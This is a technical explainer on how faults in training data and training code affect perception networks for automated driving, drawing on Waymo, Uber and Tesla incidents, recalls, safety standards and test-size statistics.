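The tool found a real fault in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm. The code assigned some information from one image to another in the same batch, so the output for an image depended on the other images in the batch. Outputs changed by up to 0.01, compared with an average size of 0.21. Gwardys notes that the loss and accuracy curves don't show the fault. In a vehicle, a fault like this could make the result for one camera depend on the images from the others.

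During training, developers also watch the loss and the size of the gradients, which determine how far each step moves the parameters. This works well for sudden failures, such as a loss that becomes infinite, but is slow to reveal subtle ones. *TTrace* (2025), which concerns training spread over several processors, gives an example in which the loss curves of a faulty and a correct program took more than 4,000 steps, or over six hours, to differ by 3%.

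Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, therefore present a tool, TrainCheck, that checks rules instead of training curves. It records training runs that are known to work, infers rules that always held in them, and reports any step of a new run that breaks one. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within a single training step, whereas existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). Most of the 20 errors were in distributed training, compilers and the libraries themselves. Rules inferred from earlier runs can't reveal a fault that those runs already contained, such as code that has never mirrored headings correctly.

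### Mutation testing

Gwardys' experiment is a form of mutation testing, in which developers insert faults on purpose to find out whether their checks detect them. They usually do this to assess test data. A developer could remove the line that mirrors the headings, retrain the detector and run the normal test. If the result barely changes, the test set contains too few turning cars or the score does not account for heading, and the test would not detect the same fault if somebody introduced it by accident.

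Inserting faults is useful only if they behave like real ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested this with 86 real faults in classification networks. They started from the corrected version of each program and inserted faults either before training, in the code or data, or after training, by altering the network. They trained every version five times and recorded the test examples that each faulty version got wrong and the corrected version got right.

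Suppose an inserted fault makes 20 test examples fail, the real fault makes 40 fail, and 10 examples fail under both. The coupling is 10/20, or 50%, because half of the examples that expose the inserted fault also expose the real one. The similarity is 10/50, or 20%, because 50 different examples fail in total and 10 of them fail under both faults.

Faults inserted before training had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest similarity for 64, with ties counted in their favour. They are therefore the better substitute for real faults, although each one requires retraining, which took days for some programs. But their typical coupling was 50 to 60% for most kinds of inserted fault and their typical similarity was 15 to 25%, close to the values in the example. They resembled flaws in code more than flaws in training data. Exposing many inserted faults is therefore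 only moderate evidence that a test set would expose real ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for object detectors.

### Networks that score alike and fail differently

Training uses random numbers, all determined by a single number called the seed, to set the initial parameters and the order of the examples, among other things. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different initial parameters. Each classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been 34%, so the networks shared most of their errors, but not all.

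The data and the loss don't determine a single network, a problem researchers call underspecification. Many sets of parameters fit the training examples about equally well but differ on inputs that the examples barely cover, which for a perception network are likely to include rare cases. Two detectors with the same mAP may therefore differ in how well they find wheelchair users, and a developer who releases one of them has in effect picked it by chance.

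There is little published evidence on this variation in driving perception. Repeated runs in the resampling study GA-EIRFS suggest a standard deviation between runs of roughly 0.4 points for mAP on nuScenes and 1.6 points for cyclists on KITTI. These estimates are very rough because each comes from only two or three runs.

The number of runs a comparison needs follows from this standard deviation, $s$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $d$ points at the usual 5% significance level, a developer has to train each version about

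$$n\approx 16\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

times.

| Score | Standard deviation | True gain | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.4 | 1 point | 3 |
| mAP | 0.4 | 0.5 points | 11 |
| Cyclists | 1.6 | 2 points | 11 |
| Cyclists | 1.6 | 1 point | 41 |

The formula is slightly too optimistic when there are only a few runs. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski cite 3 to 10 runs as common practice in machine learning, which is enough to detect a large gain in mAP but often not a gain on a rare class. Large networks are expensive to train, so many comparisons use only one run per method. In that case, a gain of half a point is weak evidence that a new method is better.

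### When a better network fails on old cases

Developers retrain their networks whenever they have new data, and each retrained network makes some errors that the old one didn't. Yan and colleagues call these negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all test cases:

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{\text{cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91% on 1,000 test cases.

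| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old network wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 40 cases (4%) and broke 30 (3%), but the change in accuracy reflects only the net gain of one percentage point. A third of the new network's errors are ones the old network did not make. If the broken cases are pedestrians at night and the fixed ones are distant parked cars, the update has made the vehicle more dangerous.

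More data doesn't prevent such flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate when developers retrain on the old and new data together, and proposes blending the parameters of the old and new networks to reduce it. Average performance can also get worse. *Data Quality Aware Approaches for Addressing Model Drift of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2024) describes a vehicle segmentation network that had more false positives and a lower F-score after its developers added new data.

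Yan and colleagues tested ways to limit flips. Their main method, focal distillation, adds a term to the loss that keeps the new network's raw outputs $z_{\text{new}}$ close to the old network's, $z_{\text{old}}$:

$$\ell=-\log p_y+\lambda\,(\alpha+\beta c)\,\lVert z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the old network classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The new network therefore imitates the old one mainly where the old one was right. The table shows results on a set of everyday images for old and new networks with the same design and training data.

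| Training method | Error rate of new network | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| More weight on images the old network got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Ensembles as old and new network | 26.0% | 1.7% |

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which cancels part of the random variation. This ensemble had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, so it is probably too slow for a vehicle. Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the flips with little loss of accuracy. Simply giving more weight to images the old network got right was unreliable, and on a second dataset it raised the flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%.

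These results are for classifying whole images, so they may not apply to detectors. Focal distillation also uses the training labels to determine whether the old network's predictions were correct. If annotators left out people half hidden by parked cars and the old detector learned to treat them as background, the method counts those predictions as correct and helps preserve the error.

A perception update can also cause problems without any negative flips. If a new detector gives a typical pedestrian a score of 0.6 instead of 0.8, a tracker that discards detections below 0.7 will no longer track that pedestrian. The problem is greater in end-to-end driving, where the planner is a network trained on the perception network's internal features. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three remedies: retraining the later networks from scratch, fine-tuning them, and converting the new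 features with a lightweight transformation so that the existing planner can use them.

### Forgetting

Negative flips become much more common when developers fine-tune an existing network only on new data, because the loss no longer penalises errors in the old conditions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into every batch, which requires keeping the old recordings and choosing examples that also cover rare cases.

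Developers can also leave the old network unchanged and train a separate one for each condition. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) does this, adding small networks that recognise the condition and select the matching network. In a test with object detectors on day and night scenes from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, the selection was correct nearly 100% of the time, and the method reduced forgetting. Day and night are easy to tell apart, but at dusk or at the exit of a tunnel, the vehicle could switch back and forth between two detectors that make different errors.

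### Regression tests

A regression test set is a fixed collection of cases that every new version has to handle. It usually contains situations where an earlier version failed, along with important cases that already work. Developers run the old and new networks on the same recordings and examine the negative flips one by one, or by slice if there are too many.

The number of cases an update breaks needs a baseline. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, ordinary retraining broke 6.4% of the cases although neither the data nor the design had changed. If an update with new recordings breaks 6%, the recordings may not be the cause. Retraining the old version with a few other random seeds shows how many broken cases to expect from chance alone. This requires a record of the exact data, code and settings used for each release.

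Some flips don't matter much. If a pedestrian's score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a single frame, that counts as a flip at a threshold of 0.5, but the vehicle may continue to track her from the frames before and after. If the label is wrong, a flip can be an improvement. Developers therefore have to look at how long an object goes undetected and how close it is. They can set a stricter limit for dangerous flips, for example by allowing none for pedestrians in the vehicle's path.

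Even if a new version passes such a test by handling all 300 cases of children at night that the old version handled, it could still fail in up to 1% of such cases overall. Like any test set, the test also becomes less reliable when developers train on its recordings to fix a failure or repeatedly use its results to choose between versions. They need other examples of the same situation for training, and new ones for the test from time to time.

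## Road incidents and recalls: what can be traced to training

To trace an incident to training, an investigator needs evidence that the perception component gave a wrong output, that this output contributed to what the vehicle did, and that a flaw in the data or the training caused the error. The investigator can find a wrong output in the vehicle's logs and replay them to check whether it affected the vehicle's behavior. Finding the cause of the error requires the training set, the labels and earlier versions of the network, which companies rarely publish.

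An incident shows only the hazardous behaviour, which is the last step of the causal chain in ISO 21448. Different faults can produce the same behaviour. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus may have missed the bus or its flashing lights. It may have recognised both but wrongly predicted that the bus was about to leave, or followed a bad rule. More training images of school buses might help with missed lights but not with a bad rule.

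### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a media report about a Waymo vehicle that had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it. According to NHTSA (2025), the vehicle steered right to avoid the front of the bus, passed in front of it to the left and drove along its whole left side. It passed close to students getting off on one side and the extended stop arm on the other. A path that fits so closely around the bus suggests that the vehicle had detected the bus, though not necessarily its signals.

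School districts reported many more cases. Austin's district reported 19 violations since the start of the 2025–26 school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). In one, a student had just walked in front of the vehicle and was still crossing the road. Atlanta's schools reported six violations between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

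Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its vehicles avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the vehicles predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a vehicle stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

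Waymo's engineers found this behaviour in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions.

By this account, the vehicles recognised the buses, and the failure was in prediction and planning. The failure resembles a negative flip, because the feature for priority vehicles existed before the update but caused this behaviour only after it. Waymo did not say whether a neural network makes these predictions or, if so, whether its training data contributed. Waymo also left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

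The explanation may not cover every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Atlanta's count began in May, so any violation there before the August release must have had another cause. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance to the district on 5 November. Some of the vehicles involved may not have had the update yet, because the rollout took until 17 November.

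Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the company's vehicles perform better than human drivers around school buses.

### The Austin recordings and what came after them

In December 2025, Waymo also collected data with the Austin school district's buses, and more violations followed in January. Atlanta's count had risen to nine by then, according to Education Week (2026), and the Austin district again asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students ride the buses.

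The best-documented case is from 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigation agency, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning, a school bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way stopped first, then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed it.

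The agent answered wrongly just before the vehicle drove on, which differs from the sequence in the recall report. Perception may still have contributed. The vehicle might have queried the agent because the network had low confidence in its reading of the lights, or because Waymo's rules require a person to confirm such cases. If low confidence was the reason, better training could reduce the number of queries, but it would not prevent agents from answering the remaining ones wrongly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it does not say in its account of another incident two days later whether an agent was involved.

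On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) describes the query as a test of the 2025 software fix. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

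A period without citations is encouraging but doesn't prove that the violations stopped. Somebody has to notice a violation and report it before the police can issue a citation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

It is tempting to conclude from this sequence that the additional data did not help. The evidence for that is weak, for several reasons:

- Neither the recall report nor the NTSB's account mentions the recordings, so it is unclear whether Waymo trained a network on them before the January incidents. Labelling, retraining, testing and release could easily take longer than a few weeks.
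- The fault that Waymo identified was in prediction and planning, which more images of buses would not correct.
- If the recordings showed staged stops, they may have differed from stops in ordinary traffic, where other cars hide the bus or drive past it.
- Nobody has published how many stopped buses the vehicles encountered before and after the fix.

The number of encounters also matters for interpreting NHTSA's statement. If the vehicles had encountered 10,000 stopped buses before the fix and passed 20, then encountered 50,000 after it and passed 30, most violations would have happened after the fix even though the rate fell by 70%. In reality, the faulty release was broadly deployed only about two months before the fix was completed, while almost a year passed between the fix and the recall query.

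The January incidents show that the fix did not end the violations. The remedy was inadequate if NHTSA finds that the vehicles kept driving for the reason given in the recall report. If the later incidents came mostly from remote assistance or missed signals, the remedy may have corrected the fault it addressed.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers also requires knowing how often each encounters stopped school buses. School Bus Fleet cites thousands of violations in Austin during the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, but human drivers also pass school buses far more often. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to check Peña's claim.

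### Flooded roads and construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected potentially untraversable water, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary remedy, it narrowed the operational design domain with weather-related controls and map changes that keep vehicles away from fast roads at risk of flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* reports that the incident happened in San Antonio and that a Waymo spokesperson said the company had identified an area for improvement.

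The vehicle therefore detected the water, and the main fault seems to be in how it responded. The perception component may still have underestimated the depth, which could happen if its network was trained mostly on puddles. Investigators would have to compare the estimated depth with the real one to find out.

The June recall for motorway construction zones, which covered 3,871 vehicles, is the clearest case in which Waymo itself named recognition as a possible problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It described two groups of incidents:

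| | Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles or events | Six events | Seven vehicles |
| What happened | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| Waymo's explanation | The vehicles did not recognise the signs | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both |

The Phoenix events fit a perception failure best. But "did not recognize" could mean that the detector missed the signs, that it misread them, or that the planner did not connect them with the closed ramp. If the detector missed them, the possible causes include too few closure signs in the training data, unlabelled signs in that data, and too high a detection threshold. The report does not distinguish between these.

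Waymo's remedy doesn't show whether training caused the failures either, because it combined several changes, and a drop in incidents wouldn't show which one had helped. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and made vehicles slow down when they might be in one. It also improved how it identifies planned construction zones in advance. A vehicle given the location of a closure in advance can avoid it even if its network still misses the signs.

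An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NHTSA. It is also unclear from the recall notice whether the software missed the barriers or detected them and planned badly. Missed detection is plausible because a hanging chain returns few laser points and covers few pixels.

### The November 2026 recalls

Waymo began resuming motorway driving on 25 June 2026, and by autumn its vehicles were again entering closed lanes. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned its driverless vehicles from the state's motorways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV cited three vehicles that entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and one that tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic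 in San Francisco, and noted that these incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions for the events in May. Waymo replied that nobody had been injured in the construction-zone events on that motorway and that it was working with the state to resume service. Waymo also restricted motorway driving in its other markets.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of which concerns closed motorway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, three more on 9 November, and a fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy. Similar incidents had returned after an update that was supposed to improve both recognition and priorities. This suggests that the update did not cover enough situations, but it does not show whether recognition or priorities fell short. Construction zones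 vary widely in their signs, cones, vehicles and lane layouts, so it is reasonable to suspect that some cases were rare or missing in the training data, but no published finding confirms this.

The other recall concerns police officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

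More photographs of police officers would probably not have prevented that collision, because the vehicle had apparently interpreted the officer's instruction correctly while the officer was in view. It needed to keep following the instruction after the officer disappeared from view. A developer could add a rule for this or train a network on sequences in which officers are temporarily hidden. Even if such training solved the problem, that would not prove that faulty training caused it.

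### Children

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. The agency is investigating whether the vehicle drove cautiously enough for its surroundings. Waymo said the vehicle detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction*, 2026).

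If that is correct, the case is mainly about how fast a vehicle should drive past parked cars near a school. But "immediately" is too imprecise to rule out a perception delay. If the vehicle braked at 7 metres per second squared, it needed at most another half metre to stop. At 17 mph, it covers half a metre in 0.07 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds between LiDAR sweeps at ten sweeps per second. The log is needed to determine when the child first became visible and when the detector returned a box.

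In November 2023, The Intercept reported, citing internal documents, that vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had trouble recognising children and might not take extra care around them. In one test, a vehicle detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a side mirror at 28 mph. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and that no vehicle, human-driven or automated, has zero risk of collision.

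A perception weakness is plausible, since detectors missed far more children than adults in experiments. But the dummy test suggests a different problem, because the vehicle detected an object and still left too little room. It may have failed to classify the dummy as a child, or it may have classified the dummy correctly and planned too close a path. Training on more images of children could improve the classification but would not make the planner leave more room.

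### The 2018 death in Tempe

The most detailed public account of a perception failure is still the NTSB's 2019 report on a crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. It could have stopped in less than a third of that distance.

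The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along a lane, although she was steadily crossing the road.

The unstable classification could have come from training. Few pedestrians push bicycles, and the training data may have contained few who did so at night, but the NTSB's report does not establish this as the cause. Discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions was a design choice. A tracker that kept them could have predicted her path without classifying her correctly.

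Uber had also designed the system without considering that pedestrians might cross outside a crossing. This could have caused a failure even with a perfect detector, because the software would not have predicted that the pedestrian would continue into the vehicle's path. When the system finally recognised the danger, it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Adding training images would have addressed only one part of what went wrong.

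### Tesla and poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla's system relies on cameras, so training can explain a missed detection only if the images still contained enough information. If glare turned the part of the image with the pedestrian completely white, no training could have enabled the network to detect her. If a person can still find her in the raw image, the network may have had too few similar images in training. In both cases, the system should also recognise that its view is poor and slow down or alert the driver. Failing to do so is a separate fault.

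### What investigators would need

In its December 2025 letter about the school buses, NHTSA asked for video of each incident with the planned paths and predicted movements, and for further views of perception or planning where the video was not enough to explain the decision. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, all related tests, and Waymo's method of detecting and classifying stopped buses. None of the 12 requests mentions training data or labels by name, though the broader requests for documents could cover them.

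To tell a data failure from a planning failure, investigators would need the following records.

| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data with the boxes, classes and confidence scores for each frame | Was the perception output wrong, and for how long? |
| A replay in which the planner receives the correct objects and signals | Would the vehicle still have behaved dangerously? |
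| Results of the previous software version on the same recording | Did an update introduce the fault? |
| Messages to and from remote assistance, with times | Did a person's answer change the decision? |
| Separate encounters with similar objects in the training data, a sample of their labels and the labelling rules | Were such cases missing or wrongly labelled? |
| Results after retraining with and without additional examples, with several random seeds | Did the data cause the wrong output? |

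Replaying the incident with corrected perception is the most direct test. In the school-bus case, investigators would change the planner's input to show a school bus ahead with flashing lights and an extended stop arm. If the simulated vehicle still drives on, better detection would not have prevented the violation. This works only if the system passes recognisable objects to its planner. In an end-to-end system, investigators would have to alter the recording itself, for instance by making the lights easier to see.

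Sometimes correcting either the detector or the planner would prevent the incident. Suppose the detector gives the cones around a closed lane a score of 0.4, below its threshold of 0.5, and the planner ranks avoiding a slow lorry above staying out of a possible construction zone. The vehicle would stay out if the detector recognised the cones or if the planner reversed that ranking. Both components therefore contributed, and if a report blames only one, the weakness in the other remains uncorrected.

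Evidence about the training data is harder to obtain. A count of similar training examples can reveal a gap, but the network may have failed for another reason. Retraining the network tests directly whether the gap caused the failure. If versions trained with extra images of closure signs detect the missed sign, and versions trained with the same number of extra images of other things do not, the shortage probably caused the miss. Investigators also need to test those versions on closure signs from other places to rule out overfitting.

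## Requirements and safety arguments for training data

Before releasing an automated vehicle, a developer has to justify the claim that its training data are good enough, although nobody can list every situation the vehicle will meet. Safety engineers set out such claims in a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For training data, the argument has to connect a possible injury to the detection performance that would prevent it, and that performance to the recordings, labels and test results.

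### What the three standards contribute

Under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the injury, how often the situation arises and how well somebody could still control it. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, or "quality management" (QM) if ordinary quality control is enough. Suppose a software crash makes a driverless vehicle fail to detect a child. The injury could be fatal and nobody can intervene, so the hazard gets level C if the probability of such situations is medium and D if it is high.

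In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW justified releasing a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They point out that ISO 26262 assumes the specified function is safe. If nobody specified that the vehicle should slow down for potholes, the analysis doesn't cover them. The standard also calls for developers to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a detector that will always miss some pedestrians.

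Under ISO 21448, which covers such limitations, developers are also expected to set a limit on acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, for example that the risk should be no greater than with a competent human driver.

A component's data can matter even when the component is rated QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when perception judges the road suitable. Wrongly activating the function was rated QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same event was serious enough to require a study of the remaining risk, and one possible cause was a flaw in what the network had learned.

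ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning and treats a dataset as a safety-critical product with its own requirements and tests.

### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Abbaspour and colleagues, whose 2025 study of dataset safety follows ISO/PAS 8800, describe these phases:

| Phase | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives the necessary content of the data from the safety requirements and the operational design domain |
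| Design | Chooses recorded, simulated or augmented data, the sensors, the extra information to store and the split into sets |
| Implementation | Collects, cleans and labels the data |
| Verification | Checks the data against the written requirements |
| Validation | Checks whether the data serve their purpose, using realistic scenarios |
| Maintenance | Watches for changes on the road and updates the data |

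Developers derive some requirements from a list of nine properties, including completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence (the absence of leakage). They find others by looking for possible deficiencies in the data, for example by applying guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a dataset. Using these guidewords, a developer would consider whether a dataset has no pedestrians at night, too few, or some labelled as something else.

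Checking a dataset against its requirements can be largely automatic. One sample requirement calls for at least 10,000 images, all labelled, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled fails. But 10,000 labelled, nearly identical frames from one street would pass. Another sample requirement excludes pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden. A dataset that follows it contains no children with only their heads visible above a bonnet, so a developer who needs such cases has to write a different requirement.

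Both examples show why validation is a separate phase. A dataset can meet every written requirement and still produce a dangerous network because somebody forgot a requirement.

### From a hazard to an acceptance test

Suppose an automated vehicle is driving at 30 km/h past parked cars at dusk when a child steps out between two of them. If the detector takes 0.3 seconds to detect the child, the brakes respond 0.2 seconds later and the vehicle decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, it stops within about 9 metres. The developer could turn this into the following chain, with illustrative limits.

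| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The vehicle hits a child who steps out between parked cars at dusk |
| Perception requirement | Detect the child within 0.3 seconds of 30% of the body becoming visible, in at least 99% of encounters within 20 metres |
| Dataset requirement | 1,000 separate encounters for training, from at least 100 streets, with the sun 0 to 6 degrees below the horizon; further encounters from other streets for testing |
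| Labelling rule | Label the child from the first frame in which any part is visible, and record the visible share of the body |
| Acceptance test | No missed child in 299 independent encounters |

Perception alone cannot remove this hazard. If the child appears 6 metres ahead, the vehicle hits her at about 24 km/h even when the detector meets its requirement. The planner therefore needs its own requirement to slow down beside parked cars.

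The 1,000 training encounters are only a starting guess. The developer has to train with growing amounts of data and check whether the miss rate keeps falling. Collecting the encounters is difficult because the developer can't put real children in front of moving cars. The developer can use dummies, simulation or recordings from a stationary vehicle instead, but has to measure the domain mismatch that each introduces.

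The labelling rule affects testing as well as training. In the first frames only a shoulder may be visible, so annotators should start from a frame where the child is clearly visible and work backwards. If the labels start 0.2 seconds too late, a detector that takes 0.5 seconds appears to meet the 0.3-second limit. A second group should therefore relabel a sample of the recordings from scratch.

### How many test encounters are enough

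If a detector misses a share $p$ of children, the chance that it finds all of $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a test without any misses has to be large enough that a detector with a 1% miss rate would pass it at most 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}=298.1$$

The developer therefore needs 299 encounters. For a limit of 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995.

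A detector that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. Allowing a few misses makes good detectors more likely to pass but requires more encounters.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.5% | With a true miss rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test, because adding encounters after a miss until the result looks acceptable gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

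The examples also have to be independent, which consecutive video frames are not. At ten frames per second, 299 frames can come from half a minute of video of one child. If the 299 frames come from 15 encounters and the detector finds the child in each encounter, the test shows only that the miss rate is below 18%.

Separate encounters can be related too, for instance because they share a street and its lighting. With $m$ encounters per street and a correlation $\rho$ between results on the same street, the effective number is

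$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten encounters per street and a correlation of 0.2 between encounters on the same street, 299 encounters provide only as much evidence as 107 independent ones, enough to show a miss rate below 2.8%. The result also applies only to encounters like those in the test, so a test with dummies in one car park provides little evidence about how reliably the system detects children in a busy street.

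### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York created AMLAS to help developers build a safety case for a machine-learning component. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. In each stage, the developer produces evidence and fills in a template that links it to a safety claim. In one example, the requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing 50 metres ahead becomes a rule that a predicted box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian.

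In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They published the complete safety case, the software and the data. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network classifies the camera image as showing a pedestrian or not, and an anomaly detector rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this simple setting, the safety case needed 34 documents and other items of evidence.

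The researchers considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. From these they derived performance limits, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and 20 data requirements. They grouped the data requirements under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. They generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures, and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. They used three of the human figures in the development data, two in an internal test and three in the final verification set. Engineers from another company used the verification set for an independent test.

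The system met all its requirements, but its results differed between the three verification figures. The table gives the number of verification images in which the system missed each figure.

| Figure | Without anomaly detector | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Road worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

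The anomaly detector rejected all the simple shapes, as the researchers wanted. But it also rejected many images of the road worker, probably because his clothes looked different from those of the three figures in the training data. The miss rate for all pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still well below the 7% limit. A separate limit for each figure would have drawn attention to the change.

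Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements covered. The data on children also show why developers have to check data requirements separately for each set. Children made up 12.5% of the whole dataset, close to the under-20s' 12% share of Swedish pedestrian deaths. But the simulator had only one child figure, a boy in a sweatshirt, and the researchers reserved it for verification, so the training data contained no children. The test was therefore a fair check on an unfamiliar figure, but a single figure is weak evidence about children in general.

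The 208,884 verification images also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because most come from 1,848 scenarios with three figures in the same landscape. "Occluded" pedestrians were those cut off by the edge of the image, not people behind parked cars. With the anomaly detector, the system missed 22% of these cut-off pedestrians.

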